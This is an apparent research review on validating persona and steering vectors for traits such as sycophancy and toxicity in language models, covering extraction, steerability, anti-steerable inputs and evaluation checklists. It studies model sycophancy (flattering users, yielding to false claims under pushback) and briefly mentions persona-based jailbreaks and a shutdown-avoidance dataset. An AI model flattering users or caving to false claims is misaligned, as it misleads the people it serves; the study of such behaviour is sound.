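The toxicity score clearly rises with the level the prompt requests. For sycophancy, the requested level accounts for a little over half of the variation in scores. The score can therefore distinguish a very sycophantic prompt from a mildly sycophantic one, but small differences in score are weak evidence. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 25 prompts. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.25 to 0.78 for an R² of 0.56, and from 0.48 to 0.87 for an R² of 0.73, the lowest in the best group. The method is therefore likely, but not certain, to work better for toxicity than for sycophancy.

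The bigger problem is that the test compares the score with what a prompt requests, not with what the chatbot does. Llama might follow a request for mild toxicity and refuse a request for extreme toxicity. Its toxicity would then peak somewhere in the middle of the scale, but the regression could still have an R² of 0.9. A prompt that asks for extreme toxicity probably contains words like "insult" and "contempt", and the projection may be measuring little more than the presence of those words. Counting them might track the requested level nearly as well, and without that comparison we can't tell how much the activations add. Haiku also wrote the system prompts that Karny and colleagues used for extraction, so its usual wording for a trait could appear in both the extraction prompts and the test prompts.

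The same problem can make a score look worse than it is. The difference between sycophancy at level 2 and level 3 isn't obvious, and if Haiku's prompts for the two levels are nearly the same, even a perfect measure of behaviour couldn't distinguish them. The low R² for hallucination may have a similar cause, since it is hard to write a prompt that makes a chatbot hallucinate a moderate amount.

Karny and colleagues chose layer 20, out of 26, using the same regressions that supply these R² values, which is somewhat circular but probably did little harm. If none of the layers had any relationship with a trait, and the layers were independent, the best of the 26 would typically reach an R² of about 0.2 on 25 prompts. Choosing one layer for all eight traits reduces the effect of chance further. Selection therefore can't explain the toxicity result, though it could account for a noticeable part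 of the 0.34 for hallucination.

Prompt length is a more serious worry for anyone using the scores. Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter prompts got scores of larger magnitude than longer prompts with equivalent content. They suggest that activations become noisier when averaged over more tokens. This explanation is odd because their formula uses only the final token, and averaging over more tokens normally reduces random noise. Perhaps their software averaged over the prompt even though the formula doesn't, or perhaps the final activation after a long prompt contains more that is unrelated to the trait. They also needed complete, properly punctuated sentences to get stable scores, which makes sense if the score depends heavily on the final token, since leaving out a full stop changes which token comes last.

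All the graded prompts were supposed to have three sentences, so the R² values leave out most of the error caused by prompt length. Someone who cuts a prompt from five sentences to one might see the sycophancy score jump even if the chatbot behaves the same. Karny and colleagues later rescaled the scores using prompts of different lengths, but this only sets the ends of each scale and doesn't correct the score of any particular prompt.

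### Matching what the model writes

Researchers can also test the projection by letting the model reply, having a judge rate the replies, and comparing the ratings with the projections. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a model fine-tuned to switch to an evil persona. Responses with larger projections onto the evil persona vector expressed the trait more strongly, and those with projections near the baseline showed little or none of it. This is better evidence than a regression on requested levels, because the rating and the projection both describe the response itself.

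But a model that switches between ordinary and evil behaviour makes the test fairly easy, because even an imprecise measure can separate such different replies. Most people who want a toxicity score for a chatbot want to know whether a new version is slightly ruder than the old one. Showing that a projection can detect this would require a good correlation between the projection and toxicity among replies that are all fairly polite.

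The same work compares two kinds of attack on an evil fine-tuned model. Successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that drew on the persona produced high projections, while direct malicious instructions that failed produced projections near the baseline. This fits the idea that the projection tracks evil behaviour, but the two groups differ in both prompt style and whether the attack worked, so a direction that detected only role-play would give the same result. Comparing successful role-play attacks with failed ones would help separate these explanations.

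System prompts create a similar problem for sycophancy. If half the replies come from a model told to flatter and half from a model told to be frank, the projections could correlate with the judge's ratings simply because they reflect which instruction is in the context. One remedy is to calculate the correlation separately for each system prompt. Another is to run the model over the finished replies again without the system prompt. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which builds an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B, records activations by running the model over finished responses.

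The judge makes mistakes too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* compared GPT-4.1-mini with two people on pairs of responses where the judge had rated one below 20 and the other above 70. For sycophancy, the two people agreed with the judge on 27 and 28 of 30 pairs. These were easy pairs, and agreement is likely to be lower in the middle of the scale. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) used the same judge to rate how well answers fitted an occupational role from 0 to 3. One of the researchers checked 50 pairs on the boundary between 2 and 3, and agreed with the judge 77.6 per cent of the time. A projection can't correlate perfectly with unreliable ratings, so a modest correlation among replies in the middle of the scale may be partly due to errors in the judge's ratings.

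Even a strong correlation holds only for the model and replies it was measured on. It can break down later, for instance if someone trains the model to lower the score.

### Changing the questions, the persona and the dataset

Repeating an extraction should at least produce the same direction. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested this on vectors for six occupational roles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each vector is the average difference in activations between a role prompt and the model's default prompt on the same questions. They extracted every vector 30 times. When they used random sampling, the average cosine similarity between two extractions of the same role was between 0.90 and 0.98. Turning sampling off made the extractions nearly identical. Every extraction was also closer to its own role's average than to any other role's, even though two of the roles were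 as similar as a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law.

All 30 extractions used the same questions and role prompts, so this shows only that random variation in the model's replies has little effect. A more demanding test compared a vector built from 15 questions in the role's own field with one built from 75 questions outside it. At the standard sampling temperature of 1, the average cosine similarity was 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles in Qwen, and 0.77 and 0.55 in Llama. The subject matter clearly affects the direction, but in most cases the vector can still be matched to the right role. The main exception was the cashier in Llama, for which only 10 per cent of the vectors built from outside questions matched the right role in one setting.

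These checks can catch an unstable vector, but they reveal little about what a stable vector does. In Qwen, adding the role vectors raised the share of coherent answers fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points. Llama's vectors were about as stable, but the best gain was 7.0 points, and there was no clear gain at two of the three temperatures. The checks also don't compare an answer's projection with how strongly the answer shows the role, so a vector could pass them without measuring the role.

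A change of persona looks more damaging. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts trait vectors again while the model plays various personas. The vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differs between personas. These differences are consistent across traits and personas, and they accompany differences in how well the vectors work for probing and steering. So a vector extracted from the ordinary assistant may become less accurate as the model moves away from that role.

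This is a problem for a tool like the one Karny and colleagues built, which scores chatbots whose personalities users invent. Suppose a sarcastic pirate persona represents toxicity along a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the assistant's toxicity vector. If the pirate's activations move 10 units along that direction, their projection onto the assistant's vector rises by only 6, so the pirate would look less toxic than an equally toxic assistant. Differences between the personas that are unrelated to toxicity could also raise or lower the score.

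*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* tries to use personas to help linear probes generalize. Its main experiments use Llama 3.2-3B, with further tests on Llama 3-8B. For sycophancy, it uses five sycophantic personas, such as a yes-man and a flatterer, and five others, such as a critic and a blunt adviser. Each persona answers the same 12 questions, and its vector is the average of the model's layer-14 activations. A second set, for deception, uses eight deceptive and seven honest personas. In both sets, the first principal component of the persona vectors cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones.

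That is a weak test, because it sorts the same personas that defined the component. A better test is whether the directions work on other people's data. The study scored the model's replies on five datasets for sycophancy and five for deception, without training on any of them. Both the first component and the simple difference between the two groups of personas separated the replies to some extent, but how well they did so varied by dataset.

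The study then trained probes on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. Some probes used the raw activations, and others used only three numbers per reply, its projections onto the first three principal components of the persona vectors. With raw activations, the sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters. A probe trained on a dataset in one cluster worked well on the other datasets in that cluster but poorly on those in the other cluster. Using only the three projections improved most transfers between datasets, especially the weak ones, but sometimes made a probe worse on the dataset it was trained on. This is roughly what we would expect if the raw probes had relied on quirks of their own dataset, since three numbers can carry much less dataset-specific information.

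The individual results are noisy because the sycophancy test sets contain only 22 to 40 replies. With 22 replies, evenly split, an AUROC of 0.8 has a margin of error of almost 0.2. Still, the two clusters are a warning that a direction may do very well on one sycophancy dataset and badly on another. Karny and colleagues validated their sycophancy vector on one family of prompts in a model of the same size and generation, so their R² of 0.56 is weak evidence that the vector measures other kinds of sycophancy.

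### Changing the model

It would be convenient for developers to keep the same trait vectors when they update a model, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* gives some evidence on how far this is possible. It extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous personas from 17 checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-3-7B, taken during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour took much longer to become steerable than evil. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. The main results also held in a second model, Apertus-8B, with some differences between traits.

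To check that this wasn't just the effect of disturbing the model, the researchers also steered with random directions and with vectors built from the same responses with their labels shuffled. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. For sycophancy, the random and shuffled vectors mostly lowered the judge's ratings, while the real vector raised them by as much as 42.5 points out of 100.

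Old vectors can steer a newer model, so something about each trait lasts through training. But the experiments don't show that old vectors can score the newer model's replies accurately. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a space this large would almost always have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0, but it is a poor basis for measurement. If an activation moved 10 units along the final direction and nowhere else, its projection onto the early vector would change by only about 3. Similarity to the final vector rose steadily during pretraining, so a small update to a finished model would probably reduce a vector's accuracy much less, but this needs to be checked after each update.

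A vector can change nearly as much when the model stays the same. For the evil persona, the study prompted the final pretraining checkpoint separately with a description of a character, a dialogue and a story. All three vectors steered the model towards evil, but the cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge that filtered the responses made little difference, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 between the two judges' vectors for each of the four traits. Someone with a limited budget would do better to try a second way of eliciting the trait than a second judge.

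### A minimum validation

None of these studies puts a sycophancy or toxicity score through every test that it needs. Before trusting such a score, a reader should ask for at least the following:

1. **A fixed recipe.** The developers should name the model, layer, token position and extraction prompts, and should settle all of them before looking at the test results.
2. **Separation on new replies.** They should report AUROC and d′, with margins of error, for replies to new questions under system prompts that played no part in the extraction.
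3. **Agreement with behaviour.** Among replies to the same system prompt, projections should rise with the judge's ratings, including over the narrow range that matters in ordinary use. People should check the judge on middling replies as well as extreme ones.
4. **Dull alternatives.** The direction should clearly beat random directions, directions from shuffled labels, the length of the reply and a count of loaded words. If a word count does as well, there is no reason to look inside the model.
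5. **A change of setting.** The results should hold on a second dataset that someone else built, on prompts of different lengths, and under personas like those in the intended use. A new version of the model needs a new validation.

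## Testing whether steering works, and on which inputs

A direction could pass every test in that list and still not change what the model does, so steering needs its own tests. The cleanest tests use two-option questions, as contrastive activation addition does, because researchers can measure the effect from the model's output without a judge.

### Measuring the effect

Before choosing its next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is

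m = logit(answer that shows the trait) − logit(other answer)

When m is 0, the two answers are equally likely. Each increase of 1 in m multiplies the odds of the trait answer by about 2.7. If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of the trait answer is 73 per cent at m = 1 and 88 per cent at m = 2. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, prefer m to the probability because it should respond more linearly to changes in the activations. A rise in m from 4 to 6 is as large as one from 0 to 2, but it raises the probability only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent, which would be easy to miss.

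They add the steering vector with seven coefficients, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and plot the average m against the coefficient. This plot is the propensity curve, and steerability is the slope of the straight line that fits it best. Because the coefficients are symmetric around zero, the slope has a simple formula:

steerability = Σ λ × m(λ) / Σ λ² = Σ λ × m(λ) / 7

Here λ is the steering coefficient and m(λ) is the average logit difference at that coefficient. A steerability of 1 means m rises by 1 for each unit increase in λ. A negative steerability means m falls as λ rises, the opposite of the intended effect.

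An input is anti-steerable if the same line, fitted to that input alone, has a negative slope. Braun more simply calls an input anti-steerable if m is lower with a coefficient of 1 than with no steering. The two definitions agree when m changes linearly with the coefficient, but can differ when it doesn't.

The average can look healthy even when many inputs move the wrong way. Here are six invented questions with a sycophancy vector:

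| Question | m without steering | m with a coefficient of 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 1.0 | +3.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.5 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +2.0 |
| 4 | −3.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The average change is +1.0, so if every input responds linearly, the steerability is 1.0. But the model becomes less sycophantic on questions 5 and 6, a third of the inputs. Steering makes the sycophantic answer the more likely one on questions 1 and 2 and the less likely one on question 6, so the number of questions where it is more likely rises from two to three. A developer who subtracted this vector to make the model more honest would make it more sycophantic on questions 5 and 6.

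The steerability of the average over inputs always equals the average of the individual steerabilities, so it can't show whether a vector moves every input by 1 or moves two thirds of them by about 2 and the rest by −1.

### Forty datasets and two models

Most early work on steering reported only averages. Tan and colleagues measured its effect on individual inputs in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly from a collection in which a language model wrote 1,000 questions for each behaviour. The behaviours include personality traits, religious and political views, and the desire to avoid being shut down. For each dataset, they used contrastive activation addition to build a vector from 40 per cent of the questions, chose settings using another 10 per cent, and tested the vector on the rest.

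In every dataset, steerability varied widely between inputs and was negative for some of them. In several datasets, close to half of the inputs were anti-steerable. We would expect about the same share from a vector unrelated to the behaviour, since an arbitrary push should raise m on roughly half of the questions and lower it on the others. A share of 50 per cent therefore means that the vector is no better than chance at moving an input in the right direction, not that it works backwards.

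Tan and colleagues also checked whether they had chosen bad settings. For the datasets that steered worst, they searched all the layers again, and the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used. Changing the range of coefficients made little difference to the overall pattern.

Sycophancy was one of the 40 datasets, but Tan and colleagues present its results only in charts and don't discuss them separately. The earlier multiple-choice test by Panickssery and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. Adding a sycophancy vector to Llama 2 13B Chat slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, so it must have had the opposite of the intended effect on at least some questions. The number of such questions can't be worked out from the average, so anyone who plans to use a sycophancy vector should count them.

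### When the answer letter matters

In some datasets, the inputs fell into two clusters, one of which was sometimes anti-steerable. The format of the answers partly explained this. Steering often worked much better when the trait answer had one letter than when it had the other, and the favoured letter varied by dataset. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", steering tended to work better when "Yes" was the trait answer. These differences appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and words in the data used to build the vectors.

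A simple example shows how this can produce anti-steerable inputs. Suppose each unit of the steering coefficient pushes the model towards the trait answer by t and towards the letter A by b. The steerability is then t + b when A is the trait answer and t − b when B is. If t is 0.5 and b is 1, the two values are 1.5 and −0.5. On a balanced test set, the average is 0.5 and half the inputs are anti-steerable. On a test set where A is the trait answer 80 per cent of the time, the average is 1.1, more than twice the true trait effect of 0.5.

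Tan and colleagues found a bias in the slope of the propensity curve. In some datasets it accounted for a large part of the variation between inputs, while in others most of the variation remained unexplained. A model's tendency to choose the letter A is a different and more familiar problem. It raises or lowers the whole curve without changing its slope, so one can measure it beforehand and subtract it.

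A chatbot's ordinary replies contain no answer letters, so this bias may not matter much outside multiple-choice tests. But other incidental features probably affect steering too. For example, a sycophancy vector might work better on questions about the user's writing than on questions about politics, and a test set with too many writing questions would then make the vector look more effective than it is.

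### Changing the prompt

A vector is of little practical use if it works only under the prompt used to build it. Tan and colleagues therefore changed either the system prompt or the start of the user's message to encourage or discourage each behaviour. For sycophancy, they added "You are a sycophant" or "You are not a sycophant". In two of their four tests, they built the vector under an ordinary prompt and applied it when the user's message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they built it under a system prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user's message did the opposite.

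On average, steering was weaker under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. But it mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well under the original prompt. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.89 between the original and changed prompts in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen.

Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. Tan and colleagues divided a transferred vector's steerability by that of a vector built under the new prompt. This ratio correlated weakly with the gap in unsteered behaviour (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). The pattern is still a problem, because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do. Stopping a chatbot from flattering users when its system prompt tells it to flatter them is probably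 one of the harder cases.

How well steering works seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the model. The correlation between a dataset's steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77 under the original prompts, although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. If a sycophancy vector works badly in one model, a vector made from the same data will probably work badly in another. The reason could be that both models represent the behaviour in a complicated way, or that the questions in the dataset are poor. Tan and colleagues also suggest that some behaviours that are hard to steer may be several behaviours under one name.

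### Predicting which behaviours will steer

Braun tried to explain these differences, using the same 36 datasets and Llama 2-7B-Chat model as in the comparison of extraction prompts. About a third of all inputs were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Changing the extraction prompts didn't solve the problem, since each of the seven prompt types left 29 to 43 per cent of inputs anti-steerable.

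Two properties of the activations used to build a vector predicted how well it would steer. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the vector:

agreement = (1/N) × Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

Here dᵢ is the positive activation minus the negative one for pair i, and v is the average of all N differences. Suppose there are two pairs, with differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). Each difference has length 5, but their second entries cancel in the average, so v is (3, 0), which has length 3. The cosine similarity of each difference with v is 3/5, so the agreement is 0.6.

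When the differences are all about equally long, the agreement is roughly the length of v divided by their typical length. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the average difference was about twice as long as v, which implies an agreement of around 0.5. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, which implies an agreement below about 0.25. So even in the most steerable datasets, v is an average of differences whose directions vary quite a bit.

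The other predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector, measured by d′. If the two groups overlap heavily, it is hard to tell from an activation's position along the vector which answer it came from, so moving it along the vector may not change the answer. In the most steerable datasets, the groups did not overlap.

Both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with the steerability ranking, the average effect and the share of anti-steerable inputs. Braun's discussion emphasizes the significance of these correlations rather than their size, but with 36 datasets, even a modest rank correlation of about 0.33 reaches the usual significance threshold.

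Part of the link between agreement and steerability also comes from the vector's length. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel and the vector is shorter, so a coefficient of 1 gives a smaller push. The link between agreement and the share of anti-steerable inputs is better evidence, because shortening a vector shrinks its effect on an input but doesn't usually reverse it.

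The lengths of the differences varied by a similar amount, relative to their average, in datasets where steering worked well and datasets where it worked badly, so length doesn't seem to be the main problem. Braun concludes that steering fails mainly because no single direction fits the behaviour, and that better training data can't fix this.

I find the first half of that conclusion more convincing than the second.

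All seven prompt types used the same 36 sets of questions, so comparing them can't rule out that some of the questions were bad. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) leave open whether the behaviour has no consistent direction or the training data fails to bring that direction out. The thesis also acknowledges that the results are correlations, from one model and one question format.

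Measuring agreement is still useful because it takes very little compute and requires no steering. Low agreement is a good reason to expect steering to work poorly, but high agreement is weaker evidence that it will work, especially for persona vectors. A fixed instruction has much the same effect on every pair, and Braun's extraction prompts with instructions produced much closer agreement but no better steering. Persona vectors also rely on instructions, so their differences could agree closely because of the system prompts, whether or not the trait has a consistent direction.

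### Steering free text

Multiple-choice tests leave out most of what people want from steering, which is a change in what the model writes. Zeng and colleagues tested this for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They built a persona vector for each trait, added it with coefficients from 0 to 2.5, and had an LLM judge rate the responses from 0 to 100. The baseline is the average rating without steering. The gain is the increase in the rating at a coefficient of 2.5, averaged over all the layers they tried. They sorted the traits with a cut at 70 for the baseline and a cut at 10 for the gain:

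| Label | Baseline | Gain | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less | 1 | 5 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b leave out one trait whose extraction failed. Moving the baseline cut to 65 or 75 changed no labels, while moving the gain cut to 5 or 15 changed at most ten labels in each model.

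Sycophancy was steerable in both models. In gpt-oss-20b, steering increased it by 32.7 points, the fourth-largest gain, behind hyperbole at 45.5. A related trait, validating a patient's feelings so readily that the model avoids any challenge, gained 35.0. In Qwen3-8B, sycophancy had one of the largest gains among general traits at its best layer. Impoliteness, which is closer to toxicity, gained an average of 40.8 points across layers in the same model.

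Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly amplifies departures from a model's trained defaults. But the scale explains some of this pattern. A trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, so it will count as natural no matter how well its vector works. Subtracting the vector would show whether steering can lower such a trait, but they didn't do this systematically.

They also ran no controls with random vectors of the same length or with vectors built from shuffled labels, as they acknowledge. Without these, we can't tell how much of a gain comes from the trait direction and how much from disturbing the model. For example, a disturbed model may well make more false statements, which a judge could rate as hallucination. For sycophancy, the OLMo-3-7B experiments described earlier are somewhat reassuring, because random and shuffled vectors mostly lowered the ratings while the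 real vector raised them. But those experiments used a different model, so they can't replace controls in these two.

Another weakness is that the judge, gpt-oss-20b, rated its own responses along with Qwen's. Zeng and colleagues compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on responses from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both judges' ratings of sycophancy, hallucination and evil rose similarly with the coefficient. This supports using gpt-oss-20b to find broad patterns, but doesn't test whether it rates its own responses leniently or harshly.

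Steering also made the responses less uniform. For the 22 traits with individual ratings, the standard deviation of the ratings within a setting rose from 12.2 points without steering to 16.9 at a coefficient of 2.5. This fits the finding that steering affects inputs differently, but it isn't evidence that any rating moved the wrong way. If nearly all ratings start close to 0, a vector that raises the rating on every input will still spread the ratings out if it raises some more than others.

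### Trait strength and coherent text

A larger coefficient usually strengthens the trait until the text starts to become incoherent. The layers after the steering layer learned to process the activations that the model normally produces, and a large coefficient can push activations well outside that range, where these layers may produce repetition or nonsense. The vector may also contain features other than the trait, and a larger coefficient amplifies those too. In free text, each damaged token becomes part of the context for the next one, so errors can build up, which a test of a single answer letter would not detect.

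No single coefficient suits every input. In the invented example above, a coefficient of 0.4 is enough to make the two answers to question 2 equally likely, but question 4 requires a coefficient of 2, which is five times as large. A developer has to choose between leaving some answers unchanged and steering others too strongly.

Panickssery and colleagues found that large coefficients made open-ended text worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers. According to Braun's summary of their results, coefficients of 1 and −1 lowered scores on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge by only a couple of percentage points. So the damage can be small at moderate strength, though such a test could easily miss problems in longer text.

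For free text, it makes sense to rate coherence as well as the trait at every coefficient. If raising the coefficient from 2 to 3 increases the average sycophancy rating from 65 to 75 but reduces the share of coherent responses from 90 to 40 per cent, the higher setting is almost certainly worse. Zeng and colleagues had a coherence prompt for their judge, but their map of traits uses only the trait ratings. Their gains at a coefficient of 2.5 therefore don't show how much coherent sycophantic text the models produced.

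Dropping incoherent responses before averaging can make the vector look more effective than it is, if steering causes incoherence mostly on questions where the model resists the trait. Evaluations can avoid this by reporting the share of all responses that are coherent and show the trait, along with the average rating.

### Checks to run

The first step is to plot the change on every input, which should show any clusters and any inputs that move the wrong way. Splitting the plot by answer letter, topic and length may show what the clusters have in common. The share of anti-steerable inputs also needs a margin of error. If the share is a third, the margin is about 4 percentage points with 500 questions and 13 points with 50.

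Testing steering on free text requires more care because a model's responses to the same question vary even without steering. Suppose that a vector raises sycophancy by exactly 10 points on every question, and that ratings of repeated responses to the same question have a standard deviation of 15 points. If we compared one steered response with one unsteered response per question, about 32 per cent of the questions would look anti-steerable by chance. With ten responses of each kind per question, the figure falls to about 7 per cent. Logit differences are computed before any sampling, so the wrong-way movement in the multiple-choice tests is not sampling noise.

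To test whether the direction matters, one can also steer with random vectors of the same length. The lengths must match because a shorter random vector would disturb the model less and make the real one look better. One random vector isn't enough, but if the real vector beats all 20 random ones, the probability that it did so by luck is 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent.

Vectors from shuffled labels are a tougher comparison than random vectors. A random vector mostly points in directions along which the model's activations hardly vary, so it may have little effect on the later layers. A shuffled vector comes from the same responses as the real one, so it points in directions along which those responses differ. It needs to be rescaled to the real vector's length, because with 250 pairs and the levels of agreement that Braun found, it would typically be four to eight times shorter, depending on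 the dataset.

Negative coefficients help separate the effect of the trait direction from general damage. Subtracting the vector should lower the trait, whereas damage may move the rating in the same direction with either sign. Suppose the average sycophancy rating is 30 without steering, 60 at a coefficient of 1 and 20 at −1. The part of the effect that depends on the sign is half the gap between the two steered ratings, or (60 − 20)/2 = 20 points. The average of the steered ratings is 40, which is 10 points above the unsteered rating, so the other 10 points of the rise from 30 to 60 appear with either sign. This calculation fails when the unsteered rating is near 0 and has little room to fall.

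The steerability measure that Tan and colleagues use already includes this check. Its coefficients are symmetric around zero, so any effect that is the same for both signs cancels out of the slope. Zeng and colleagues compare a positive coefficient with no steering, so the gains they report include both the effect that depends on the sign and the effect that doesn't.

Finally, the developer should repeat the test with the kinds of prompts the chatbot will receive in use, including ones that work against the steering. For a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, these should include system prompts written to elicit warmth and praise, and messages from users who insist they are right. The layer and coefficient should stay fixed, since choosing new ones for each prompt would hide the failures the test is meant to find.

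## Sycophancy: one direction or several, and does it carry only sycophancy?

A vector can pass every check so far and still be mislabeled as sycophancy. It might lower a sycophancy rating by making the model disagree with everything, or by removing flattery while the model still endorses false claims.

Models' behaviour gives reason to doubt that sycophancy is one quantity. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models at successive stages of training. In OLMo 3 7B, instruction tuning, which trains a model on example replies, cut the rate at which the model dropped a correct answer under pushback from 78 to 61 per cent. But it raised the rate at which the model sided with the user's stated opinions from 72 to 80 per cent, and a score for social sycophancy, such as validating users and accepting their assumptions, from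 53 to 84 per cent. The other two models changed in the same directions. The starting figures are rough because models often answer incoherently before instruction tuning. Still, a single sycophancy score could not describe this change, because one measure fell while the other two rose.

### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for the same kind of split inside the model. They sorted replies by whether the model gives the user's answer and whether that answer is true:

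| User's claim | Model gives the user's answer | Model gives another answer |
|---|---|---|
| 18 − 12 = 6 | "6": genuine agreement | "5": incorrect disagreement |
| 18 − 12 = 5 | "5": sycophantic agreement | "6": correct disagreement |

A reply in any cell can also contain praise. There is no factual test of whether praise is deserved, so the team introduced the user as a mathematics professor to ensure that calling them brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would be insincere.

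A question counts only if the model answers it correctly when the user gives no opinion. Under that condition, the correct answer must be at least 2.7 times as probable as the next most likely one and must appear in at least 80 per cent of 50 sampled replies.

The questions came from nine datasets covering arithmetic, cities, Spanish words and other simple facts. The direction for each behaviour is the average activation at the end of replies that show it, minus the average for all other replies. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and partly recovered from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

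A cosine similarity near zero doesn't prove that the model has a separate feature for sycophantic agreement. Suppose that it has only two relevant features, at right angles to each other: one for agreeing with the user and one for the answer being true. Let a and t be the differences that these features make to an activation. If the four cells of the grid are equally common, comparing sycophantic agreement with the other three cells gives a vector proportional to a − t, and doing the same for genuine agreement gives a + t. The cosine similarity between them is

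cos = (‖a‖² − ‖t‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖t‖²)

This is close to 1 when t is short, as we might expect in early layers, before the model has computed the answer. It is 0.07 when t is about 93 per cent as long as a. So two general features could produce the whole pattern. This explanation is an inference that Vennemeyer and colleagues don't test. If it is right, their main claim would still hold, because the model would still distinguish the two kinds of agreement. But their sycophantic agreement direction would be a mixture of agreement and falsehood.

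They also steered along each direction. The table gives the average change in the target behaviour across layers, then the average of the largest change in either of the other two behaviours, both in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
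| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise is separate from agreement, but weaker evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate from each other. After the filter, the unsteered model agrees with essentially every true claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement has little room to rise and sycophantic agreement has little room to fall. The team then pushed sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single vector for agreeing with anything would look selective in both tests, because adding it would raise only sycophantic agreement and subtracting it would lower only genuine agreement.

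A test on harder questions avoids this problem. It uses common misconceptions from TruthfulQA, without the knowledge filter. Before steering, 49.8 per cent of Qwen3-30B's replies agreed with a false claim and 6.2 per cent agreed with a true one, so both rates could rise or fall. Subtracting the sycophantic agreement vector lowered false agreement by 4.5 percentage points and true agreement by 0.2. Adding the genuine agreement vector raised true agreement by 2.9 points and false agreement by 0.9. These effects are small and come from one layer of one model, but they are better evidence that the vectors are selective than the larger effects on easy questions.

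In SYCON-Bench, a set of longer conversations, the user keeps pressing a false assumption for several turns. The sycophantic agreement vector made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement vector. The number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 with the sycophantic agreement vector and 0.10 with the genuine agreement vector. Neither vector changed the amount of praise. Neither benchmark tests whether the praise vector works in realistic conversations.

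Earlier researchers steered sycophancy with a single vector, but their success is not evidence that sycophancy is a single thing. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that a difference in means overlaps with everything that differs between the two sets of examples used to compute it. If the positive examples contain both flattery and false agreement, adding the vector can increase both.

### Facts, opinions and motives

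Sycophantic agreement may itself divide further. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or stays neutral, and the user pushes back. The model's next reply is sycophantic if it accepts the claim or adopts the opinion. The team trained linear probes on the end of these conversations and measured AUROC on both types:

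| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The difference-in-means vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Steering results were consistent with this. In Gemma, each vector worked about as well on the other type of sycophancy as on its own. In Llama, the opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by up to 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19.

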